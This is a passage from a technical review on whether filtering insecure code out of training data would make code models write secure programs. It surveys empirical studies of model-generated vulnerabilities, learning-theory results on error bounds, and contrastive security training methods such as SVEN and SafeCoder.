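By contrast, a line of source code that contains a password (CWE-259) is wrong in almost any program. A rule can often recognise such a line, and a developer can delete it from the training data without losing anything useful.

A composition flaw has no such line. The pieces in the examples above were a length limit, a function that resolves paths, a permission check, an HTML encoder and a query with a parameter. Most of these are good security practice, and a developer who removed them from the training data would remove the code that a model needs to write secure programs.

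Some composition flaws are still small enough for a filter to catch. The unsafe path check is two lines long, and a rule can look for a check followed by a call to `realpath`. MITRE rates static analysis as highly effective for length errors in multi-byte text, wrong output encoding, and gaps between check and use. That rating seems generous, given how many vulnerabilities Semgrep and CodeQL missed in the tests described earlier. A tool also has to examine both halves of the flaw together. If the check is in one function and the file is opened in another, a filter that examines functions separately will miss the flaw. Even when a filter removes a complete example of the flaw, both halves remain elsewhere in the training data.

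MITRE rates static analysis as "limited" for detecting missing authorisation, where the right check differs between applications. Tools can recognise common ways of checking permissions, but they can also raise false alarms, since some pages are meant to be public.

### How common each kind is

Public vulnerability records give a rough idea of how often developers report each kind of composition flaw. The counts in this table come from GCVE, Radical Notion's *CWE-180*, and the CVELogic database's *CWE-862*, *CWE-838* and *CWE-135* pages.

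| Kind of flaw | Entry | Recorded vulnerabilities | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation | CWE-862 | 8,145 | CVELogic |
| Gap between check and use | CWE-367 | 1,408 | GCVE |
| Check before decoding or resolving | CWE-180 | 45 | Radical Notion |
| Wrong encoding for the setting | CWE-838 | 12 | CVELogic |
| Wrong length for multi-byte text | CWE-135 | 2 | CVELogic |

The low counts probably reflect how people label these mistakes more than how often programmers make them. Someone who finds a buffer overflow may record it as a buffer overflow, even if the cause was a mix-up between bytes and characters. For the same reason, text with the wrong encoding is often recorded as cross-site scripting. Of the 45 records for CWE-180, 39 are from 2026 and 3 are from 2025. It's unlikely that programmers began making such an old mistake 13 times as often within a year. More likely, people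 began to look for it or to use the label.

Missing authorisation (CWE-862) is a common weakness, with 8,145 records, and it has been in every edition of MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses since 2020. But CWE-862 covers every missing permission check, including those that a programmer working alone forgot, so only some of these records are cases where two parts of a program each left the check to the other. The records also cover all kinds of software, whether written by people or by models, so they can't show how often code models make these mistakes.

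## Do models copy their flaws or create them?

A model could write an insecure program because it learned an insecure pattern from its training code, or because it introduced a flaw while combining or adapting secure code. Removing insecure examples could prevent copied flaws but not new ones, so the value of training only on safe code depends on how common each kind is.

A finished program rarely shows whether the model copied a flaw or created it, so the evidence is mostly indirect. An unsafe database query looks the same whether the model learned it from GitHub or failed to account for the fact that a name in the query came from a web form.

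### Mistakes that several models share

If models learn their flaws from public code, models trained on much the same code should make the same mistakes. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) looked for shared mistakes in scripts that an office worker might request. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each wrote one script that collects product prices from web pages, one that emails a list of people, and one that sorts new files into folders. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then reviewed the nine scripts and merged its findings into 17 types of flaw.

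Nine of the 17 flaws appeared in code from all three models, and only three were unique to one model. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the models build the same tool in similar ways, with the same weaknesses.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers told Claude Code to list at most five issues per script, and it listed the maximum of 45 for the nine scripts, so the limit alone made the three models' totals similar. Nobody checked the findings by hand, and Claude Code, the only reviewer, may report the same problems whenever scripts are similar.

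Some of the flaws also stemmed from the request itself. The researchers asked for a price collector that reads whatever web address the user supplies. If the script doesn't check the address, it can be made to fetch pages from a company's internal network, which the review counted as a serious flaw. Two programmers who had never seen each other's code could easily both leave out that check.

In a larger study, *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) found a shared mistake in C programs. They gave each of seven models 500 requests, 100 each on memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and the handling of outside input. They checked the resulting 3,500 programs with COBALT, an analyser they built. COBALT looks for suspicious patterns and then, where it can, uses a mathematical solver to search for an input that triggers the flaw. It flagged 55.8% of the programs,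 and the solver found such an input for a little over half of those.

All seven models made the overflow mistake described in the previous section, multiplying to find how much memory to reserve without checking that the result would fit. Blain and Noiseux suggest that the models learned this from public C code, which they say usually leaves out the check. That is plausible, but they did not examine any training code or count how often the check appears. Models might also leave it out because programs pass ordinary tests without it.

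Some of these programs may not be vulnerable in practice, because COBALT's assumptions don't always hold. Its solver assumes that the number of items can be any 32-bit value and does the multiplication in 32 bits. Most current computers would use 64 bits, so the same input would not overflow. The flaw also disappears if the calling code limits the number of items. Still, Blain and Noiseux ran seven of the flagged programs, chosen from several categories, and six failed as predicted.

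The case that models copy their flaws is stronger when researchers first find the flaw in public code. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) started with a path traversal flaw that appears in many GitHub projects. The researchers then asked chatbots for code to do the same job, without mentioning security, and 76 of the 80 answers were vulnerable. The chatbots could produce the flaw even when asked for a secure version.

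In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), Guo, Ye and colleagues tested whether models repeat specific past mistakes. They took 546 bugs from open-source Java projects, gave seven models the code that came before each faulty line, and compared the next line each model wrote with the original bug and the later fix. On average, a model wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones. About 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the original mistake, and for GPT-4o the share was 83%.

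These were general bugs, not security flaws, and an identical line does not prove that a model memorized it. In the paper's main example, the programmer wrote `p1` instead of `p2`, the object the line should have used, and GPT-3.5 did the same. The model may have seen that line in training, but the mistake is also easy to make without having seen it.

### How much training code models repeat

Researchers can test for copying more directly by comparing a model's output with its training data. Earlier studies cited by Improta and colleagues found that code models rarely repeat training code word for word, and that removing duplicates from the data can reduce such repetition further.

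A model can also copy what a function does without copying its text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, using open models whose training data is public. They compared two versions of each model, from before and after it trained on a certain set of code. Both versions received the opening of a function from that set, including its name and inputs, and wrote the rest. A coding agent then ran the original function and the two completions on about ten inputs.

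The researchers counted a function as copied if the later version of the model reproduced it and the earlier one did not. The comparison matters because a model can write the same code independently. In the Rust sample, for example, the earlier version of one model wrote 4.3% of the functions almost word for word.

By this measure, the models copied 0.3% to 1.0% of functions nearly word for word. They copied the behaviour of another 0.3% to 3.4% in different words. In one case, the model reproduced a function's fixed values for particular cities in a completely restructured program. The true rates may be higher, because some of the functions had also been in the earlier version's training data.

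In the Python sample, the training data contained an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning for each function that the model copied in different words, compared with 14 for each function it did not reproduce. An insecure habit that thousands of programmers have written in slightly different ways would fit this pattern, although the study did not look at security.

Some recent models repeat much more. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents build whole projects from a specification, then measures how many of the overlapping 12-token sequences in their code also occur in the public project on which the task is based. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, more than half of the sequences matched in 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks. Eight other models had no task with that much overlap. Code that overlapped heavily with the working original was still far from guaranteed to work.

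So most of the models tested rarely copy long passages, but this is weak evidence about whether they copy small insecure patterns. The missing overflow check involves a single line, which is too short and too common to trace to a source.

A model can also create a vulnerability by copying a function exactly. This happens if it reproduces TensorFlow's `slice_size` in a program that lets untrusted users choose the number of parts.

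### Errors with few examples in the data

Improta and colleagues trained one copy of a model on ordinary code and another on cleaned code. Their experiment offers some evidence that models create errors. The copy trained on ordinary code often made two mistakes that were rare in its fine-tuning data. It wrote `if` statements whose branches did the same thing, and it left out the parentheses needed to run a function in Python. Mainly because of these two mistakes, maintainability issues rose from about one per 100 functions in the training data to almost nine per 100 in the output.

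Semgrep classes both as maintainability problems, but a missing pair of parentheses can matter for security:

```python
if user.is_admin:     # always true if is_admin is a function
    delete_account()

if user.is_admin():   # runs the function and uses its answer
    delete_account()
```

Python treats a function that has not been called as true, so the first version would let every user delete the account. If `is_admin` is a stored value instead of a function, the first version is correct. Scanning one function often doesn't reveal which it is, so some of the reported errors may be false alarms. Improta and colleagues do not say whether any of these errors caused a vulnerability.

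A model can learn a mistake from its training data even when the mistake is rare there. When the researchers removed the flagged functions from the training data, maintainability issues in the output fell by 71%. The model had apparently learned these mistakes from a few examples and then made them more often than programmers do.

The pattern was different for syntax errors, which affected 0.84% of the fine-tuning functions but 7.13% of the functions the model wrote. Removing every broken function that Semgrep could find from the fine-tuning data lowered the model's rate only to 6.68%, so most of these errors didn't depend on broken examples there. A few may come from broken code in the pretraining data, but a model can also mismatch brackets without having learned the mistake from an example.

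Security issues fell by 45%, a drop between these two results in size. The comparison suggests that the balance between copying and creating flaws differs by type of error. The 45% drop doesn't mean that the model copied 45% of its security flaws and created the rest, because it had already seen unfiltered code in pretraining.

Models can also combine things they are unlikely to have seen together. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked language models to write short texts on a given topic using several randomly chosen language skills. There are so many possible combinations that most can't have appeared in training, yet GPT-4 had some success with five skills at a time. The test used ordinary text, but writing a new program requires the same ability. A new combination of functions may break a precondition that no earlier program broke.

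Even training on text that contains no code can increase the flaws in a model's programs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on comments from news websites and then had them solve the HumanEval programming problems. The rate of flaws in their code rose by 16% after training on polite comments and by 34% after training on hostile ones. The programs worked at least as often as before.

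The new training data can't have taught the models insecure code, but it may have weakened secure patterns they had learned earlier, so that older insecure patterns appeared more often. The result warrants some caution because HumanEval consists of small exercises in which serious vulnerabilities are unlikely. Pylint, one of the two tools used to find flaws, also checks for general programming errors, so some of the increase may have little to do with security.

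### Flaws that models can recognise

Models often write flaws that they can recognise. In an earlier round of their study, Blain and Noiseux gave five models 50 requests each and collected the programs in which the solver had found an input that triggered a flaw. They then asked each model to review its own flawed programs for vulnerabilities. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable.

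In a separate test, they repeated the 50 requests with an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow.

| Model | Programs flagged | Flagged with security instruction | Own flawed programs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% | 14 of 17 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% | 12 of 18 |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% | 17 of 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% | 13 of 19 |
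| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% | 14 of 18 |
| All five | 64.8% | 60.8% | 70 of 89 |

The instruction lowered the number of flagged programs from 162 to 152 out of 250. It had almost no effect on memory allocation, even though it mentioned overflow. Blain and Noiseux see this as further evidence that the models learned an insecure coding pattern from their training data.

The 78.7% score on the review test is less impressive than it looks, because every program in the test was flawed. A model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%, as Mistral Large did. We can't tell how much of the score reflects real recognition without also testing the models on sound programs. But the result agrees with Kabanov's finding that models could often name the right defence but then left it out of the program.

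Mou and colleagues found that models that are worse at recognising vulnerable code also tend to write more of it. Being able to recognise flaws therefore helps, but it isn't enough to stop a model from writing them. This does not settle whether models copy or create their flaws. A model could copy a flaw that it would recognise in review, because the flaw is common in its training code. It could also create one by leaving out a check while focusing on making the program work, as people do.

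The same model, with the same training, does better when asked to look for flaws, which suggests that developers can change more than the training data. The benefit of a simple instruction varies widely between studies, though. Kahn and Hastings cite work by Bruni and others in which a short security reminder cut vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's code by up to 56%. For the same model, Blain and Noiseux measured a drop of only about 12% (from 66% to 58%). The tasks differed, and reminders seem to help especially little with integer overflow.

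The types of flaw that models avoid are also evidence against simple copying. SQL injection is one of the most common security issues in public Python code, according to Improta and colleagues, yet Mou and colleagues found that most models avoid it well. The same models did badly on integer overflow and system command injection. The difference probably depends on how often the training data shows the secure version of an operation compared with the insecure one, and on how much later training focused on that flaw. Programmers have been warned about SQL injection for decades, and the safe query is now standard.

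### The wording of the request

Small changes in a request can also affect the security of the code. In *The Language of Security* (2026), Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues took 150 requests for programs likely to contain a flaw and made thousands of variants by deleting one phrase at a time, from single words to whole clauses. Three open models, Qwen 2.5, Phi-4 and Athene-V2, wrote each program in C, Java and Python, and CodeQL checked the programs for flaws.

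Most deletions made little difference. Across the three models, CodeQL flagged 39% of the Python programs written from the original requests and 43% of those written from the variants. In Java the share rose from about 8% to 9%. Some deletions appeared to matter more, especially those that removed a condition such as "only if" or a word such as "valid" or "authorized". This is to be expected, since a request without the word "authorized" no longer includes the permission check.

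The paper also reports that deleting a phrase late in a request was very dangerous in Python. When the phrase came from the sixth sentence, CodeQL flagged between 86% and 100% of the programs. But only long requests have a sixth sentence, and they may describe riskier tasks. A fair test would compare each shortened request with its original.

CodeQL flagged about 1% of C programs or fewer, while COBALT flagged most of the programs in *Broken by Default* that involved memory or integer arithmetic. Both the requests and the tools differed. Blain and Noiseux ran CodeQL on 90 programs for which their solver had found an input that triggered a flaw, and CodeQL flagged none. The low figure for C may therefore reflect CodeQL's limits more than the models' skill.

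A model trained on fixed data can produce either secure or insecure code for nearly the same task, depending on how the request is worded. This is compatible with copying, because the wording may determine which learned pattern the model uses. But the amount of insecure code in the training data isn't enough to predict how often the model's output will be insecure.

### Examples in the request

A model might also copy flaws from code in the request. Wu and colleagues tested this with 200 functions from BigVul, a dataset that includes the versions before and after each security fix. They showed six models either the vulnerable or the fixed version and asked for similar code. The instructions ranged from following the general style to imitating the exact pattern.

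Which example the models saw made little difference. Models shown vulnerable code produced 1.0% to 5.5% more vulnerabilities, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing them fixed code did not help either, and about 45% of the programs were vulnerable whichever example was used. Wu and colleagues conclude that the flaws come from patterns learned in training, which one example can't easily change.

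The effect may also have been weak because the "vulnerable" labels in BigVul and similar datasets are often wrong, as Risse and colleagues found, so the two examples in many pairs may have been equally safe. Even a real flaw usually depends on code outside the function, which the models did not see. Repeating the experiment with flaws that are visible in a single function would be more informative.

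### Repeated edits and larger projects

Programmers often ask a model to revise code several times, and each revision can break something that worked. For example, a later request might add more users to a program that contains the original `read_message` function from the previous section. If the model overlooks that the function relied on there being only one user, it creates a flaw, even if it never learned from insecure examples.

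Wu et al. and Cicalese et al. both cite earlier experiments in which repeated revision by a model, without human review, increased the number of serious flaws. Revision aimed at security can instead reduce flaws. In Bruni et al., models that had to criticise and correct their own code repaired about half of its vulnerabilities. The purpose of a revision probably matters more than the number of revisions, since a model asked to add a feature is unlikely to re-examine older code.

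In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found that nine agents given tasks that were each harmless on their own produced exploitable code in 53% to 86% of cases. The low scores on SusVibes, where agents add features to large existing projects, also fit the idea that flaws arise when new code is combined with old code. But the SusVibes tests show only whether the finished feature is vulnerable, so they don't distinguish between an agent writing an insecure function and joining secure ones badly.

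### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have traced model output containing a composition flaw to training data known to be free of that flaw. Such a study would give the clearest evidence that models create vulnerabilities by combining safe pieces of code. The main obstacle is that most developers do not disclose their training data, and He and colleagues list tracing outputs to their sources among the field's open problems.

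The closest result is from the cleaning experiment, where security issues remained after filtering. But the pretraining data was unfiltered, and nobody separated the remaining issues contained in one line from those that arose from a combination of lines.

The path check from the previous section would make a good test case. Researchers could take an open collection of code and remove every example that checks a path before resolving it, while keeping the many correct uses of both steps. They would then train one model from scratch on the filtered collection and another on the original, and ask both for programs that open files. If the model trained on filtered code still put the steps in the wrong order, it would have created the flaw. The difference in how often the two models made this mistake would show how much of the problem came from copying.

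The filter would have to detect when the two steps are in the wrong order, even if they are in different functions, a case current analysers often miss. Training two models from scratch is also expensive. Small models would cost less, but they make so many errors of every kind that the result might not apply to the models people use.

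## Would perfectly clean data still yield insecure programs in theory?

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on code known to contain no vulnerabilities, but the ideal case can be studied mathematically. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, assumed that every training example is correct and proved that a model can still have an unavoidable minimum error rate. They focused mainly on false statements, but their theorem covers errors of any kind.

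### A minimum error rate

The theorem starts from a finite set of plausible texts, divided into |V| valid texts, which form the set V, and |E| errors, which form the set E. All the training data comes from V. The pretrained model gives every text a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability of the texts in E.

The proof uses such a model as a classifier. In the "Is-It-Valid" test, half of the texts come from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Its error rate on this test is err_iiv.

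The last quantity is the calibration gap, δ. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the difference between how often the model writes one of these texts and how often they occur in the training source. Kalai and colleagues' Corollary 1 then states that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Suppose there are 10 valid texts, all equally common in the training source, and 1,000 errors. The model has learned eight of the valid texts and writes one of those 82% of the time. It can't distinguish the other two from the errors, so it spreads the remaining 18% evenly over 1,002 texts. Each gets a probability of about 0.02%, below the 0.1% threshold.

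- The classifier wrongly rejects two of the ten valid texts. Valid texts make up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.10.
- |V|/|E| is 10/1,000, or 0.01.
- The model writes the eight learned texts 82% of the time, but they make up 80% of the source, so δ is 0.02.

The error rate must therefore be at least 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.17. The actual rate is just under 0.18.

The general proof handles the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must write that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the probability of meeting it in the test. If the classifier rejects valid texts, those texts make up some share of the training source, and a well-calibrated model gives nearly the same share of its output to texts below the threshold. At most |V| of the texts below the threshold are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|,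 so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. In the example, the model writes the eight learned texts slightly too often. It could reduce its loss by making them all a little less likely, and training normally makes such simple corrections. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Later training can therefore make a model so much less calibrated that the bound no longer constrains it.

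### Secure programs as the valid texts

Kalai and colleagues' theorem is simple to extend to code security, though they do not do so themselves. Let V be the set of plausible secure programs and E the set of plausible insecure ones. If the training data is perfectly clean, every training program is in V, and the theorem's bound becomes a minimum rate at which the model writes insecure programs.

That minimum may be zero or less, depending on |V|/|E|. A person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is tiny, but a programming task can have many secure solutions. If there were half as many secure programs as insecure ones and the other numbers stayed the same, the bound would be 0.20 − 0.50 − 0.02 = −0.32, which is below every possible error rate. With these values of err_iiv and δ, the bound is useful only if insecure programs outnumber secure ones by more than about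 5.6 to 1.

Nobody can count the plausible programs for a real task, but a simplified case shows roughly how the ratio of secure to insecure programs changes. Suppose a program involves several security decisions, each with one safe and one unsafe option, and is secure only if every choice is safe. With one decision, there is one secure program and one insecure one, so the ratio is 1 and the bound is useless unless the classifier is wrong more than half the time. With three decisions, there is one secure program and seven insecure ones, a ratio of 0.14. With ten, the ratio is below 0.001. Counting versions with different variable names would multiply both numbers equally. The bound is therefore more likely to be informative for a whole application than for a single function, provided the model still misclassifies programs often enough.

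How often a model makes errors depends on what it has to learn. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. But they found no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic.

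Much of secure coding follows rules. "Resolve a path before checking it" applies to every path, and a model could learn it from correct examples. Other security knowledge is more like birthdays, which have to be learned one by one. Examples include whether a function takes a size in bytes or characters, or whether it encodes apostrophes by default. Even with flawless training code, a model might get these details wrong for libraries that few programs use.

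The theorem also requires that each text be valid or invalid on its own. Kalai and colleagues mention a question about "phones" whose writer meant landlines. Nobody can judge an answer to it without knowing that. Similarly, the safety of TensorFlow's `slice_size` depends on its callers. The bound therefore fits complete programs better than individual functions.

### Adding the request

People usually ask a code model for something specific, so Kalai and colleagues also prove a version with prompts. If V_c and E_c are the valid and wrong answers to a prompt c, then

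err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max |V_c| / min |E_c| − δ

The ratio now divides the largest number of valid (secure) answers to any prompt by the smallest number of wrong (insecure) answers to any prompt. Suppose one prompt has 3 secure answers and 300 insecure ones, and another has 900 and 90,000. Each has a ratio of 0.01, but the formula uses 900/300 = 3, which makes the bound useless. A single prompt with hardly any insecure answers, such as a request to sort a list, could make the bound useless for a whole collection of prompts. Applying the theorem to groups of similar prompts would avoid this, but then the model has to be calibrated within each group.

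If every prompt has exactly one valid answer, a separate theorem applies that needs neither the ratio nor δ. With two possible answers, the error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could achieve. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", the model has only "out of" to work from in both cases. It can't distinguish the sentence that should end in "her mind" from the one that should end in "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time. A modern code model uses far more of the text, and for a choice that follows a simple rule, the lowest misclassification rate could be zero.

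### Models that escape the bound

A model that only repeats valid training examples never makes an error. In the example with 10 valid texts, a model that wrote only the eight it had learned would have an error rate of zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because δ would be 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 and the lower bound on the error rate would be −0.01.

Such a model gives the other two valid texts a probability of zero, so its loss on them is infinite. It also can't write anything new, though that ability is the main reason to use a code model instead of a search engine. Even a secure program can become unsafe when its code is copied to a new place.

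A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". So even with clean data, errors aren't inevitable for every system. The bound applies to a model that is trained to match the whole training source and can't reliably tell valid texts from errors.

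### Learning from valid examples alone

An older branch of theory, which began with E. Mark Gold in 1967, studies what any learner could achieve with an unlimited supply of valid examples. A "language" can be any set of texts, such as the set of all secure programs. The learner has a list of candidate languages that includes the true one. An adversary shows it the texts of the true language one by one, in any order, but must eventually show them all. After each text, the learner guesses which language is the true one, and nobody tells it whether it is right. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct.

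Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even for regular languages, which are simple enough for a machine with a fixed amount of memory to recognise. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains why, using sets of whole numbers. In a simplified version, the true set is either all whole numbers, including the negative ones, or all those from some negative number upwards.

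The adversary shows −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "from −1 upwards", or it would fail if that were the true set. The adversary then shows −2 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −2 upwards", then shows −3, and so on. The learner keeps changing its guess forever, while the adversary gradually shows every whole number. Guessing "all whole numbers" from the start doesn't help, because if the true set is smaller, no valid example will ever prove the guess wrong.

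A theoretical objection to safe-only training is that if a learner's idea of secure code is too broad, no secure program will contradict it.

But a code model only has to write secure programs, not identify the whole set of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed Gold's task so that, from some point on, the learner must write only valid examples it hasn't seen. They proved that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning any collection that can be arranged in a numbered list, even an endless one. With the whole numbers, for example, a learner that has seen 5 can safely write 6, because every candidate that contains 5 also contains 6.

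In general, the learner first discards every candidate language that the examples contradict. It then goes down the list of those left and picks each one that is contained in all the ones before it. The picked languages form a chain in which each contains the next, and the learner writes from the last one it has reached. After enough examples, the true language is permanently in the chain. Every later language in the chain is contained in it, so whatever the learner writes is valid, although the learner never identifies which language is the true one.

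In principle, a learner given only secure examples can keep writing new programs and eventually stop writing insecure ones. This is the most favourable theoretical result for safe-only training. It doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues' bound, because this learner isn't designed to match the probabilities of the training source. However, the learner may make many errors first, and it has no way to detect when it has made the last one.

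### Avoiding errors or covering everything

The learner avoids errors by drawing its output from an ever smaller part of the true language, a problem that Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) call mode collapse in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*. A code model that did this might write only secure programs but handle only a narrow range of tasks.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that a learner can't both avoid errors and cover every valid text whenever Gold's task is impossible for the collection. Their proof covers a broad class of generators, including all those that write one token at a time. If such a generator's output matched the true language exactly, a learner could solve Gold's task by comparing the candidate languages with that output. For generators that eventually settle on a fixed range of output,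 error-free generation remains impossible even if they may leave out a finite number of valid texts.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes Kleinberg and Wei's result that, for countable collections of languages, a learner can eventually stop making errors and still cover half of the true language. No learner can guarantee more than half, because the adversary can use the other half as examples, which the learner is not allowed to repeat.

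Panigrahi and colleagues then let the learner keep making errors forever, at a limited rate. They found that for any rate above zero, some collection can be learned at that rate but at no lower one. Those collections are uncountable, whereas any security rule people can write down belongs to a countable list, so this result matters less for code.

### What labelled errors add

Gold also showed that a learner can identify the true language in any countable collection if it sees every text, valid or not, with a correct label. Kalavasis and colleagues used this to show that, with such labels, a generator can produce every valid text and no invalid ones.

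*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) considers a detector that must decide whether a model ever writes anything invalid. This is exactly as hard as Gold's task if the detector sees only valid examples, but it is always possible if the detector also sees invalid examples labelled as such. A security checker trained only on secure programs would therefore face the same obstacle as the model it checks.

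Full labelling is hard to achieve, and a partial set of bad examples may not be enough. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models a learner that sees texts from a desired language and a harmful one, each labelled with its source. The learner has to write texts that are in the desired language but not in the harmful one. The two languages can overlap, so a text first shown as desired may later be shown as harmful. Similarly, a working program can be public for years before anyone reports its vulnerability.

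Anastasopoulos and colleagues proved that no learner can always identify the safe set, and that generating safe texts is at least as hard as Gold's task of identifying a language from examples. They explain that harmful examples don't make identification easier because some invalid texts belong to neither the target language nor the harmful one, so the learner never sees them. A list of known vulnerable programs would likewise leave out many bad ones.

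In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees pairs of texts, one valid and one invalid, without being told which is which. They report that these pairs are less useful for identification than valid examples alone when the data is error-free, but can be more useful when it contains mistakes.

For instance, suppose exactly one of infinitely many functions is insecure. If a clean collection may contain one mistake, it could include every function, and the learner could not tell which one is insecure. If the learner sees pairs instead, the insecure function appears in every correct pair, so it eventually stands out even if a limited number of pairs are wrong. This matters for real safe-only training because the filter always misses some insecure code. Experiments are needed to determine whether showing real models labelled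 insecure code helps.

### From the limit to real models

The limit theorems guarantee success only after some finite number of examples, which may be enormous. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Language Generation in the Limit*, showed that for context-free languages, which describe most of the syntax of programming languages, no algorithm can always calculate a sufficient number, even with only two candidate languages. For regular languages the number can be calculated, but it grows extremely fast. With three candidates, a two-letter alphabet and machines of at most ten states, their general guarantee requires 2¹⁰⁰⁰ examples. They also proved that the number needed for the worst collections grows almost as fast as this guarantee. The set of secure programs is far more complicated than any of these languages.

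These results describe worst cases, and the code on GitHub isn't arranged to mislead a learner. Kalavasis and colleagues also studied examples drawn at random. In that setting, the chance that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner makes an error falls exponentially as the number of examples grows, though when this decline begins depends on the language and on how common each text is. Even with random examples, the conflict between avoiding errors and covering everything remains.

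Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm must also be able to check whether any text belongs to any candidate language. If the candidates are rules for secure behaviour, this means deciding whether an arbitrary program obeys a rule, which no algorithm can do in general. Real code models instead learn by reducing a loss, and the theorem doesn't show that this leads to the same result.

Kalai and colleagues' bound is closer to how developers train models. Developers can estimate one of its terms, δ, by comparing a sample of the training data with a sample of the model's output. But nobody can list the plausible secure and insecure programs for a realistic request, so the ratio |V|/|E| can't be calculated, and the formula can't give a minimum rate of insecure code for any actual model.

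## Does it help to show a model insecure code labelled as insecure?

Contrastive training uses the insecure code that safe-only training discards. Developers train a model on secure and insecure versions of the same code, with each version labelled. In theory, labelled errors can help, as the previous section explained. They also help in practice, but much of the benefit of contrastive training comes from the secure examples, and the first results overstated that benefit.

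### Learning from a security fix

The best-known early method is SVEN, which He and Vechev (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Models to Generate Secure and Vulnerable Code*, first presented under the name svGen. They collected functions from GitHub as they stood before and after programmers fixed a vulnerability. One of these fixes, for a cross-site scripting flaw, changes a single line:

```python
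content = await self.content                     # before the fix
content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)  # after the fix
```

The fix leaves the rest of the function unchanged, so ordinary training on both versions would mostly teach the model code unrelated to the flaw. He and Vechev therefore gave each token a mask value, m, which is 1 if the fix changed that part of the code and 0 otherwise.

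They did not change the model's own parameters. Instead, they trained two short sets of numbers called prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. Loading a prefix before the model starts writing steers everything it writes afterwards. The training has three parts:

1. Each prefix learns to make the changed tokens of its own version likely. This is the usual loss, counted only where m is 1.
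2. A contrastive loss pushes the two prefixes apart on those tokens.
3. Where m is 0, a further term keeps the model's predictions close to what they were without a prefix.

The contrastive loss is

loss = − Σ mₜ log [ P(xₜ | own prefix) / (P(xₜ | own prefix) + P(xₜ | other prefix)) ]

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens. Suppose the next token of the fixed version is `escape`. If the secure prefix gives it a probability of 60% and the vulnerable prefix 20%, the fraction is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. If both give it 40%, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69.

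Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev tested SVEN on 18 scenarios with CodeGen, a code model with 2.7 billion parameters. The model's programs were secure 57% of the time without a prefix, 82% with the secure prefix and 35% with the vulnerable one.

The mask has a weakness when the flaw is a missing check. In the example above, the fix only adds a call, so the insecure line contains no wrong token. When He and Vechev masked single characters, insecure versions like this one gave the model nothing to learn from, so they masked the whole changed line instead. That works if the fix is in the same function, but when the missing check belongs in a caller, the function that needs it may look the same before and after the fix.

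### A penalty on the insecure version

SafeCoder, described in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024), mixes pairs of secure and insecure code into ordinary fine-tuning. This trains the model itself to write secure code rather than insecure code, so users don't need to load a prefix.

To find the pairs, the team searched 145 million changes on GitHub for messages that suggested a security fix, and found about 150,000. They could run CodeQL on the projects for about 25,000 of these, and in 1,211 cases it found a vulnerability before the change and none afterwards. After cleaning, 465 pairs remained. Adding SVEN's data brought the total to 1,268.

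GPT-4 wrote one request for each pair, describing what both versions do without mentioning security. The model then trains on the secure version with the usual loss and on the insecure version with a penalty called the unlikelihood loss:

penalty = − Σ mₜ log(1 − P(xₜ | request, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

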